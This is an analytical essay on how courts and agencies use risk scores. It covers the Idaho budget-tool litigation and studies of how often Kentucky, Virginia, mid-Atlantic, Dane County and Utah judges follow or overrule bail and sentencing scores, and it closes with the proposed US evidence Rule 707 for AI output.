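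Winmill faced a similar problem with explanations that people wrote. The Idaho department's third proposed notice let the assessor tick a box saying that she had "verified" a change in someone's abilities. Winmill rejected it because it did not clearly require her to say how. Someone whose budget fell because a relative said he could now dress himself needs to know who said it before he can show that it is wrong.

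### Why these claimants won and Loomis lost

Eric Loomis's complaint about his COMPAS score was much like the Houston teachers'. Like him, they could see some of the inputs, including which pupils the program had linked to them, but could not check the calculation. The Wisconsin judges thought seeing some of the inputs was enough, while Smith did not.

The courts differed mainly in how they decided whether the score mattered. Houston argued, as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor. Smith looked at the district's targets, its dismissal policy and letters it had sent to teachers, and wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the scores. The Court of Justice likewise relied on what banks usually did with a low score. The Wisconsin court largely took the sentencing judge's word that COMPAS had made no difference. Evidence of how people use a score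 across many cases is a better guide than one official's account of a single case, because people may not know how much a score influenced them.

The Idaho claimants were also far better equipped for litigation than Loomis. They sued as a group, could question officials under oath, and had lawyers who spent more than four years on the case. Winmill awarded them about $400,000 in legal fees for only part of that work. Loomis brought his challenge as an individual, and the rules of evidence did not protect him. These differences help explain the results but hardly justify them, since a teacher facing dismissal ended up with a better right to check a score than a man facing prison.

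Data protection law lets someone like CK ask for the reasons behind a score without suing as part of a group or proving that the score was wrong, but getting them can take years. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment on what the agency owed her.

### What happened in Idaho afterwards

The Idaho department agreed in a settlement to replace its budget tool, aiming to finish by 2019. It missed that date and then a court deadline of June 2022. The publisher of the new assessment it had chosen would not let participants see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, another judge ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual from participants throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

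In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt for the delay and ordered it to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He did not think the department had acted in bad faith, and he rejected the claim that it had gambled on a secret tool, since nobody had foreseen the problem with the manual. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a document in the Idaho Legislature's records, described the department as "back to square one" in January 2026.

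The people who sued have still gained something substantial, because each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011 until a new system is ready, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But they can only use those budgets if someone will provide the care. In 2026 lawmakers cut $21.8 million, for the year from July, from payments to companies that help disabled people live at home. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that the cut reversed part of a 2022 pay rise, which some lawmakers said had been meant partly for the budget tool that never arrived. The owner of one company said she would have to let her programme director go, and that further cuts would probably close her business.

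## Bail and sentencing scores: how often judges overrule them, and with what result

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing on condition that a score never decides the sentence. That makes judges the main protection against a wrong score, and this protection works only if they depart from scores in the right cases. Court records show that judges often override scores, meaning that they decide against the recommendations attached to them. It is much harder to learn whether overrides correct mistakes, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

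### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, but for decades judges did not have to consider the score. In 2011, after ten years of growth in its jails and prisons, the state passed a law requiring judges to consider it. The law also recommended that they release anyone with a low or moderate score without money bail, which is money a person has to post to leave jail.

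*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how these decisions worked. A court employee interviewed the arrested person and added up points from yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the person's arrival in jail, the employee phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge decided in a few minutes and could overrule the recommendation with only a few words, such as "flight risk".

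Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation, found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 per cent to 67 after the law, then fell below its earlier level within a couple of years. The rate would have reached 100 per cent if judges had always followed the recommendation to release these defendants without money bail. The median judge did so for only 37 per cent of them, and so overruled the recommendation nearly two times in three. Some judges followed it for more than 70 per cent of defendants, and others almost never did.

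The law changed what judges ordered, at least for a while. The Intercept (2020) reports that an earlier study by Megan Stevenson found a rise of 13 percentage points in releases without bail in the months after the law took effect. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. The overall release rate probably changed less because many of the people excused from paying bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

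A before-and-after comparison may understate the law's effect. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. The cases that reached judges may therefore have been more serious on average, which would have lowered the release rate.

### What the recommendation added to the score

Judges could already get the risk levels before June 2011, and the law did not change how court staff calculated them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone. The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, and leaves out the offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so their cases show roughly what would have happened without one. The share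 of decisions requiring no money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise in the high-risk group.

Part of that rise could still come from the scores, because the law made it compulsory to discuss them on the phone and some judges may not have heard them before. Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, whose scores were almost the same. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. If judges had always known the risk levels, the increase of 6.2 percentage points would be the effect of the recommendation.

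To estimate how often judges had known them, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 / 9.9). If *R* is the effect of the recommendation and *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then

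6.2 = *R* + (1 − 0.8) × *L*.

*L* can be at most about 8.1 points, because 80 per cent of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap from before the law. *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants just over the line avoided money bail, so the recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in these borderline cases. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the earlier gaps are fairly rough estimates.

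Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk, yet the share of decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. The increase is hard to explain by anything the judges learned from the score.

Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended release. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have felt bound by a statute that made release the default, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The study does not separate these motives.

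The 9.9-point gap between "low" and "moderate" is evidence of deference, meaning that seeing a score moves a judge's decision towards it. A defendant who scores 5 barely differs from one who scores 6, but judges heard different labels for them and treated them differently. So Kentucky judges overruled the recommendation most of the time, but the label still influenced them.

The recommendation also contained a policy choice that no validation study could test. About 90 per cent of cases fell below the cut-off for lenient bail, although judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have meant recommending lenient bail for scores below 4, rather than below 14. A Kentucky judge who overruled the recommendation might have agreed entirely with the score but been less willing than the legislature to take risks.

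### The same score for Black and white defendants

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants in Kentucky gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges who heard more cases with Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

A gap can open this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge hears 900 white and 100 Black defendants and increases lenient bail by 20 percentage points for both groups. Another hears 500 of each and increases it by 5 points for both. On average, white defendants gain about 15 points and Black defendants 7.5. A reviewer would have to compare the judges to find the problem, because neither the score nor either judge's decisions would show unequal treatment on their own.

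### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia attached its recommendation to a sentencing score. After lengthening sentences for violent crime and requiring people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85 per cent of their terms, lawmakers worried about overcrowding. They asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders who posed the least risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. Virginia adopted the tool statewide in 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud cases. It applied only to people who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail.

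Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders went from 34 per cent to 33, and the incarceration rate from 81 to 82. (Some people are in both figures, because a short jail term in place of prison counted as diversion.) The median judge diverted only about 40 per cent of the people the tool recommended for it. The strictest judges diverted around 20 per cent and the most lenient almost 70. Stevenson and Doleac note that some judges may have had too few local alternatives to jail, but diversion was also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

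These averages do not prove that judges ignored the score, because judges might have diverted more people with low scores and fewer with high ones, and the two changes could have cancelled out. The variation between judges is better evidence that the tool failed to make sentencing consistent. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) also found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the tool. The judges they surveyed were "quite divided" in their attitudes to risk assessment at sentencing. They add that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations that other areas of law have on what such assessments should contain and how experts should review them.

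According to Albright, later work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing found that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Albright also cites it as evidence that decision-makers may respond to an algorithm differently depending on a person's age or social position. A judge who overrules a high score for a 19-year-old may accept the prediction but think prison is the wrong punishment for someone so young.

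Nobody can classify sentencing overrides simply as right or wrong, because judges have several legitimate aims in sentencing and a risk score addresses only one of them.

### What the detained defendants would have done

Bail is easier to study because the judge's task is narrower. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. Bail judges there must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. Researchers can therefore test whether a judge who overruled the score predicted this misconduct better than the score did.

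Researchers can observe misconduct only among the defendants whom judges released. Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 13 miss court or are arrested, a rate of 16 per cent. The score would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Ten of those 70 missed court or were arrested. The other ten were in jail, so researchers cannot observe what they would have done if released.

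| If the ten had been free | Misconduct among the score's 80 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None gets into trouble | 10 | 12.5% |
| All get into trouble | 20 | 25% |

The score does better than the judge under the first assumption and much worse under the second. With assumptions this extreme, the city's real data are consistent with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the score.

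How the court assigned judges helps narrow this range. About 60 judges covered the court in shifts, and people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to them almost by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge detains some low-scoring defendants and another releases all of them, the second judge's cases show how low-scoring defendants behave when free, including the kind the first judge detained.

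At the lower scores, at least one judge did release everybody. Elsewhere the researchers had to extrapolate. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of score cut-offs. For each judge they then calculated

difference = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate,

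with the score releasing the same share of defendants as the judge. Without that last condition, a strict judge could look skilful and a lenient one careless just because they preferred different release rates. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

### Most judges did worse than the score

The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool added up points, and the judges had been trained in how it worked and had a full list of what it counted, so they were much better able to question it than Loomis's judge was to question COMPAS.

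The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues overruled 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all recommendations. Angelova and colleagues estimate that, for 90 per cent of the judges, the defendants they released had a higher misconduct rate than if the judges had followed the score. The other 10 per cent did better than the score. On average, the judges' decisions added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, about 15 per cent of its usual level.

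The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40 per cent. The estimate that 90 per cent did worse than the score is much more certain. Its standard error is 6 points, so the true share is still likely to be a large majority.

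Releasing every defendant would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, below the 15.9 per cent among those the judges actually released. If that is right, the people the judges detained were, on average, safer than the ones they released. But the standard error on the lower figure is one percentage point, so the difference could be due to chance. Releasing everyone would also have increased total misconduct. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those committed misconduct, compared with about 15 if all 100 had been released.

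When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the score. They ran this analysis, and another that counted only violent arrests, because judges might look inaccurate if they care more about violence than about missed court dates. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial equality, since more accurate judges tended to produce smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the score did.

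However, the judges had little chance to learn anything the score had missed. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, usually without questions from the judge. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders offered only perfunctory information. A judge who hears real argument about a defendant's circumstances might overrule a score more wisely, so the 90 per cent figure should not be applied to every court.

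### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the score about as often as the others, at similar points on the scale and for people with similar records. Judges' experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict how well they did. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers had no clear explanation for this.

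This group is broader than the 10 per cent who beat the score. Estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify that 10 per cent, so the researchers compared the judges who were very likely doing worse than the score with everyone else. The differences seem to last, since a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64.

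The groups apparently differed in how they used facts that the score left out. The weaker judges were much less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

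They also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. In the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Usually the judge had not released the violent defendant, so the judge was not learning from a mistake. Angelova and colleagues think that a vivid event made judges overestimate the risk. Albright suggests that judges may instead have feared more public scrutiny after such a crime.

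The weaker judges set money bail more often, even though the report did not cover what a defendant could afford. The better judges used supervision, drug and alcohol treatment, and orders to stay away from victims more often. If treatment or supervision kept some defendants out of trouble, the better judges may have been better at helping people as well as at predicting what they would do.

Twenty-eight judges also answered a survey about what mattered to them when they set bail. The better judges said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and money. The differences are only suggestive because the survey covered so few judges, but they point in the same direction as the court records.

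### Why judges overrule

Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the overruling to judges' need to be reelected or reappointed. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone who would have been harmless. Kentucky's circuit judges face election and Virginia's face reappointment by the legislature, both every eight years. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. However, two successive governors had supported reform, and the law made many other changes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the score itself.

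Albright collects anecdotes that fit the idea of political cover. During New York City's bail reforms, judges reportedly "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Following a lenient recommendation can therefore protect an official from blame, and overriding a harsh one exposes the official to it.

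Judges in the mid-Atlantic city were far more likely to overrule recommendations to detain than recommendations to release, which fear of blame alone would not explain. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, even on a minor charge, while judges were legally supposed to release most defendants. The people judges released against the recommendation had fewer past arrests than those they detained, and more of them faced drug or traffic charges. The judges seem to have thought the recommendation was too blunt, which is a respectable reason to overrule it, although most of them chose the wrong people to release.

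In the same city, the pretrial officers who prepared the reports could also recommend an override if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Albright reports that researchers who have observed courts describe a "decoupling" between how designers expect people to use an algorithm and how people actually use it.

### Overruling a score is not the same as checking it

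Judges who reject a recommendation half the time are plainly not following it blindly, but a score's errors can still affect their decisions. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler way of recommending a sentence. The study examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation. Judges were free to ignore the figure, but when it was too high or too low, some of the error still carried over into the sentence.

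Similarly, the mid-Atlantic judges overruled more than half of the recommendations to detain, but their release rate still fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain. Some of that drop could reflect a real increase in risk between that score and the one just below it. To separate deference from the increase in risk, researchers have to withhold the score from judges in randomly chosen cases.

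A judge who is checking a score should overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. An override rate doesn't measure this, since the better and worse judges in the city had similar rates. The rate also doesn't distinguish judges who doubted the prediction from those who only disliked the policy attached to it, as many in Kentucky may have. Frequent overrides therefore show that people disagree with an agency's tool, but the agency can't cite them as proof of human oversight.

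An appeal court is badly placed to find out more. It usually sees one case, perhaps with a reason as short as "flight risk", and if the defendant stayed in jail, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. The court system as a whole has better information because it can follow what happens to the people each judge releases. Where it assigns cases more or less at random, it can also compare judges fairly. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which released defendants later missed court or were arrested, so that judges can learn which facts outside the score are worth acting on.

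## Randomised trials of a bail score in Wisconsin and Utah

Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have tested how a bail score changes judges' decisions by providing it in some randomly chosen cases and withholding it in others. Earlier evidence was weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review that pooled 22 non-randomised studies. It found somewhat less jailing and reoffending where courts used risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

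### A score that anyone can calculate

Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted. It uses nine facts about a defendant, which do not include race or sex: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, past misdemeanour convictions, past felony convictions, past violent convictions, missed court dates in the last two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence of incarceration.

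Each fact is worth a whole number of points, which the designers apparently set by fitting a statistical model to past cases and rounding the results. Court staff convert the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent arrest. They then use a table to turn these results into a recommendation, such as release with a monthly phone call. Each jurisdiction writes its own table, so a person with the same scores can get different recommendations in two counties.

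The score's factors and points are public, so a defence lawyer with the client's criminal record can work it out by hand. Eric Loomis could not do this with COMPAS. The trials therefore test how advice affects judges when they can check it, and are not evidence of how judges cope with a secret formula.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also paid for some of the research on the trials. The results were disappointing, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers of favouring their funder.

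### Odd and even cases in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner holds a hearing soon after an arrest and chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", for which the arrested person only signs a promise to return to court. Most of the research refers to these commissioners as judges.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not time a charge to obtain or avoid a score. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and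 family.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most detailed results come from its first year and cover 1,891 people. Judges saw the score for 948 of them and did not see it for the other 943. They demanded cash bail from 25.6 per cent of people when they saw the score and 25.2 per cent when they did not. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the score did not significantly reduce the judges' errors and did not make them better at choosing when to overrule it.

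The full trial had the same result. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that 28 per cent of people were arrested again in cases with the score, compared with 27 per cent in cases without it. The score had no significant effect on missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

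In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, county manager Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final report.

### Why 70 per cent agreement is not 70 per cent deference

Staff calculated the PSA even when they withheld it from the judge, so the researchers could see how often judges made the recommended decision without knowing the recommendation.

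| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Judges who saw the score agreed with the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases, or 75.5 per cent. Judges who had not seen it agreed in 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9 per cent, because judges and the formula assess most cases similarly. Deference therefore accounts for only 5.6 percentage points of the agreement, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

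Judges who never saw the score made decisions that matched it 70 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this as the rate for judges who had the score.

The table also shows why the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges imposed it in 52 per cent of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43 per cent if they did not. When the recommendation was a signature bond, seeing it reduced the use of cash bail from 15 per cent to 11 per cent. The two shifts nearly cancelled out, which may also have happened in Virginia.

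In the full trial, the shift was larger for some high-risk people. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, judges gave signature bonds to 58 per cent when they didn't have the score and 45 per cent when they did. Most of the others got bail of $500 or less.

Some of this deference probably happens when the judge has no firm view. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

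That remark also points to a small weakness in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision, but this might not be true if the judge announces the recommendation in front of them. Lawyers on both sides also saw the printout, so the 5.6 points may be partly due to lawyers changing their arguments.

### Why nothing changed afterwards

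Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect on arrests and missed court dates, and call both guesses. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it more often than people with low scores, but the difference was surprisingly small.

The second is that the bail decision itself made little difference to what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would get into trouble under one bail decision but not under a stricter one. The rest would behave the same way under either.

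If that is right, even an excellent score could have had very little effect. Suppose the score changed six decisions in every 100, all for the better, and bail affects the behaviour of one person in 20. The score would then alter the outcome of about three cases in every 1,000. The first-year sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. With about 945 people in each group and a rearrest rate near 27 per cent, chance alone can easily produce a gap of four percentage points. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it does little to rule out a small one.

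### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the score would have performed without a judge. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have done neither without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because the judge imposed bail.

Random assignment avoids this problem when comparing judges with and without the score. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom the same unknown number, *N*, would behave well on a signature bond. Judges without the score give signature bonds to 60 of those *N* people, and judges with it give them to 58. The number who got cash bail unnecessarily is then *N* − 60 in the first group and *N* − 58 in the second, so the second group has two more errors whatever *N* is.

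This doesn't work for the score alone, because the county never used it alone to decide a case. The researchers could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed, with no clear reduction in the other kind of error.

The main reason is that the score's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions. In cases judges decided without the score, it would have recommended cash bail for 36.5 per cent of people, while the judges imposed it on 25.2 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of people in the study were arrested for a new violent crime. If the aim is to prevent violence, a system that requires cash bail from 36 people in 100 will do so unnecessarily for about 30 of them, even if it includes everyone who would have been violent. At the judges'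 rate, cash bail would be unnecessary for at least 20.

Someone who cares much more about preventing crime than about unnecessary bail might accept that. The researchers therefore varied the relative weight of the two errors. For violent crime, the judges did better as long as an unnecessary bail order counted at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken signature bond. For missed court dates, the minimum was 1.63 times. The score alone was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

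They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the real judges and made more errors. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence about them. Llama 3 also lacked the police officer's account and the lawyers' arguments, which a newer model would also need for a fair comparison with the judges.

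These findings seem to contradict Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of a mid-Atlantic city, in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than the score, but the two comparisons were different. The city study compared each judge with the score at the same release rate, so it measured only how well each picked whom to release. The Dane County comparison kept the recommendation's own cut-off, so a strict cut-off counted against the recommendation. The two places also used different tools, and the city's judges chose between release and detention with little help from lawyers. The city's researchers had to extrapolate, whereas Dane County's accepted a range of possible answers.

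Both findings can be right, because a score can rank defendants better than most judges do and still come with a recommendation that is too harsh. In Dane County, the ranking seems to have been weak as well.

### Utah's paper files

Utah offered a cleaner test because its judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four counties. Judges logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history they chose to look up. Nobody argued for either side. Half of the defendants, chosen at random, also had a PSA in the file, and defendants who were arrested again stayed in the same group. Defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that the software could not read.

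The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. The Utah agreement figures in the table come from adding up the paper's counts of decisions and recommendations.

| Share of cases | Dane, no score | Dane, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matches recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge requires no cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Utah's judges were much harsher than the recommendations. Without the score, they required cash from most of the people for whom the PSA would have recommended release on a promise to return. Seeing the score raised agreement with the recommendations by about six points in both Utah and Dane County, so Dane County's much higher overall agreement doesn't by itself show that its judges trusted the score more.

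In Utah, decisions shifted mostly towards leniency. The share of people released without cash bail rose by more than a quarter, though some of them stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an earlier charge. Combining the rearrest rates for each type of case gives about 16 per cent without the score and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score therefore spared some people cash bail with no clear rise in rearrests, which is a better result than Dane County's, at least for anyone who thought Utah's judges were too strict to begin with.

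Imai and colleagues don't give a single verdict, because they think risk scores measure the wrong thing. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released without conditions, but the judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of rearrest if released without conditions. Cash bail would cut the first one's chance to 10 per cent and leave the second one's at 40. They get the same risk score, although bail is useful only for the first. Bail may also raise some people's chance of rearrest, for example because they lose a job while they look for the money.

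The researchers tried many assumptions about how bad it is for a crime to occur, for a judge to impose cash bail, and for that bail to be unnecessary. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the better the judges with the score tended to look, because those judges imposed it less often. Under other assumptions, the judges without the score did better or the data were inconclusive.

Part of this analysis also assumes that defendants with similar files are comparable, which random assignment does not guarantee. The researchers needed this assumption to estimate how people would have behaved under a different bail decision. They had the files the judges saw, and used a language model to turn the officers' accounts into data. If a judge reacted to a detail the model missed, the estimates could be inaccurate.

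### Faults too rare for a trial

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the small effects as reassurance that judges are not relying too heavily on scores. That is true on average, but a serious fault in a few cases might not show up in an average. In Dane County's first-year sample, a clerical or software error that gave one person in 1,000 the wrong score would probably have affected a single defendant. That person could have been jailed because of it without noticeably changing any of the rates the researchers compared. Finding such an error requires checking individual scores, which the PSA's public formula makes possible.

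The trials also provide little evidence about the habits judges form over time. Dane County's judges handled cases with and without a printout for two and a half years. Some may have learned the simple formula well enough to guess the score without it, which would make the measured effect too small. Judges who get a score in every case for ten years might come to depend on it, or stop reading it, as many in Kentucky seem to have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for studies that follow judges for longer.

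The researchers measured arrests, court attendance and time in jail, but not what happened on appeal. A recommendation in the file might help a defendant show that a judge's decision was unreasonable, or it might protect a harsh decision by making it look objective. The trials provide no evidence about which is more common.

### Testing judges on invented cases

Researchers can examine how judges use a score more closely with invented cases, because every judge sees the same facts. In 2020 Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave judges a description of an offender to sentence, and varied whether the offender was relatively poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to lock up the better-off offender and more likely to lock up the poor one. A trial that measured only the average sentence could miss this difference. But the judges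 knew that nobody would go to prison, so real sentences might not follow the same pattern.

A smaller study, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022), tested whether explanations help. Eight sitting judges from two states, all of whom already used the PSA, thought aloud over video calls as they decided invented cases. They first saw the defendant's details and the recommendation, then a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have produced a different recommendation, such as one missed court date instead of two. The researchers hoped this list would show the judges how sensitive the recommendation was to small differences.

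At first, the judges mistook the changes for new facts. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed court date. Another could not understand how the same person's record had become both better and worse. In a real court, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone over a conviction that never happened.

Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them and kept their decisions. The researchers gave the last four judges a longer introduction, with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea correctly, but they still did not use it when deciding cases.

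Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but here the question was how a formula would have behaved. Only one judge saw the point of that question, saying that if one small change moved the recommendation a long way, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math".

The evidence is thin, since it comes from eight judges and one page layout. Still, the explanation tested here is close to the kind that the EU's Court of Justice suggested for people scored by a credit agency. It may work better for them than for judges, because they have a reason to look for the fact that counted against them, while a judge with a full docket has little reason to investigate the formula.

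Several judges said that they normally paid more attention to the charge and the criminal record than to the PSA, and one had "pretty much disregarded" the scores. But some who played down the PSA said that they followed it when the score was very high or very low, or when it was close to their own view. The trainers had told judges that the decision was theirs, but added that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. One judge nevertheless believed that officials had asked judges to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate them.

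In Dane County and Utah, the score changed only about six decisions in 100. Judges have reasons to play down a score's influence, but a judge might honestly not notice an effect this small. The trials could measure it only by comparing hundreds of cases. Loomis had nothing to compare his case with, and neither did the appeal judges who accepted what his sentencing judge said about COMPAS.

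## The draft US evidence rule for AI output

Evidence rules generally do not apply to bail hearings like those in Wisconsin and Utah. They do apply at trial, but a party may get around the strictest of them. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it may not cover a technician who only ran it. Sometimes the party doesn't need the technician either, because Rule 902(13) lets a written certificate authenticate a computer's output. A prosecutor whose program may be unreliable may therefore be better off without an expert, who would have to defend it.

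The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has spent three years studying how to regulate AI evidence. Its proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. In May 2026, Judge Furman, the committee's chair, set out a heavily revised version and reported that the committee had decided not to move ahead with it yet.

### The 2025 text and the 2026 redraft

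The committee decided against adding a passage about machines to Rule 702 because it had amended that rule only in 2023, and because the passage would be too specific for a rule that covers every kind of expert. Judge Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, who work together on AI evidence, had proposed building parts of the Daubert test into the existing rules, according to Thomson Reuters.

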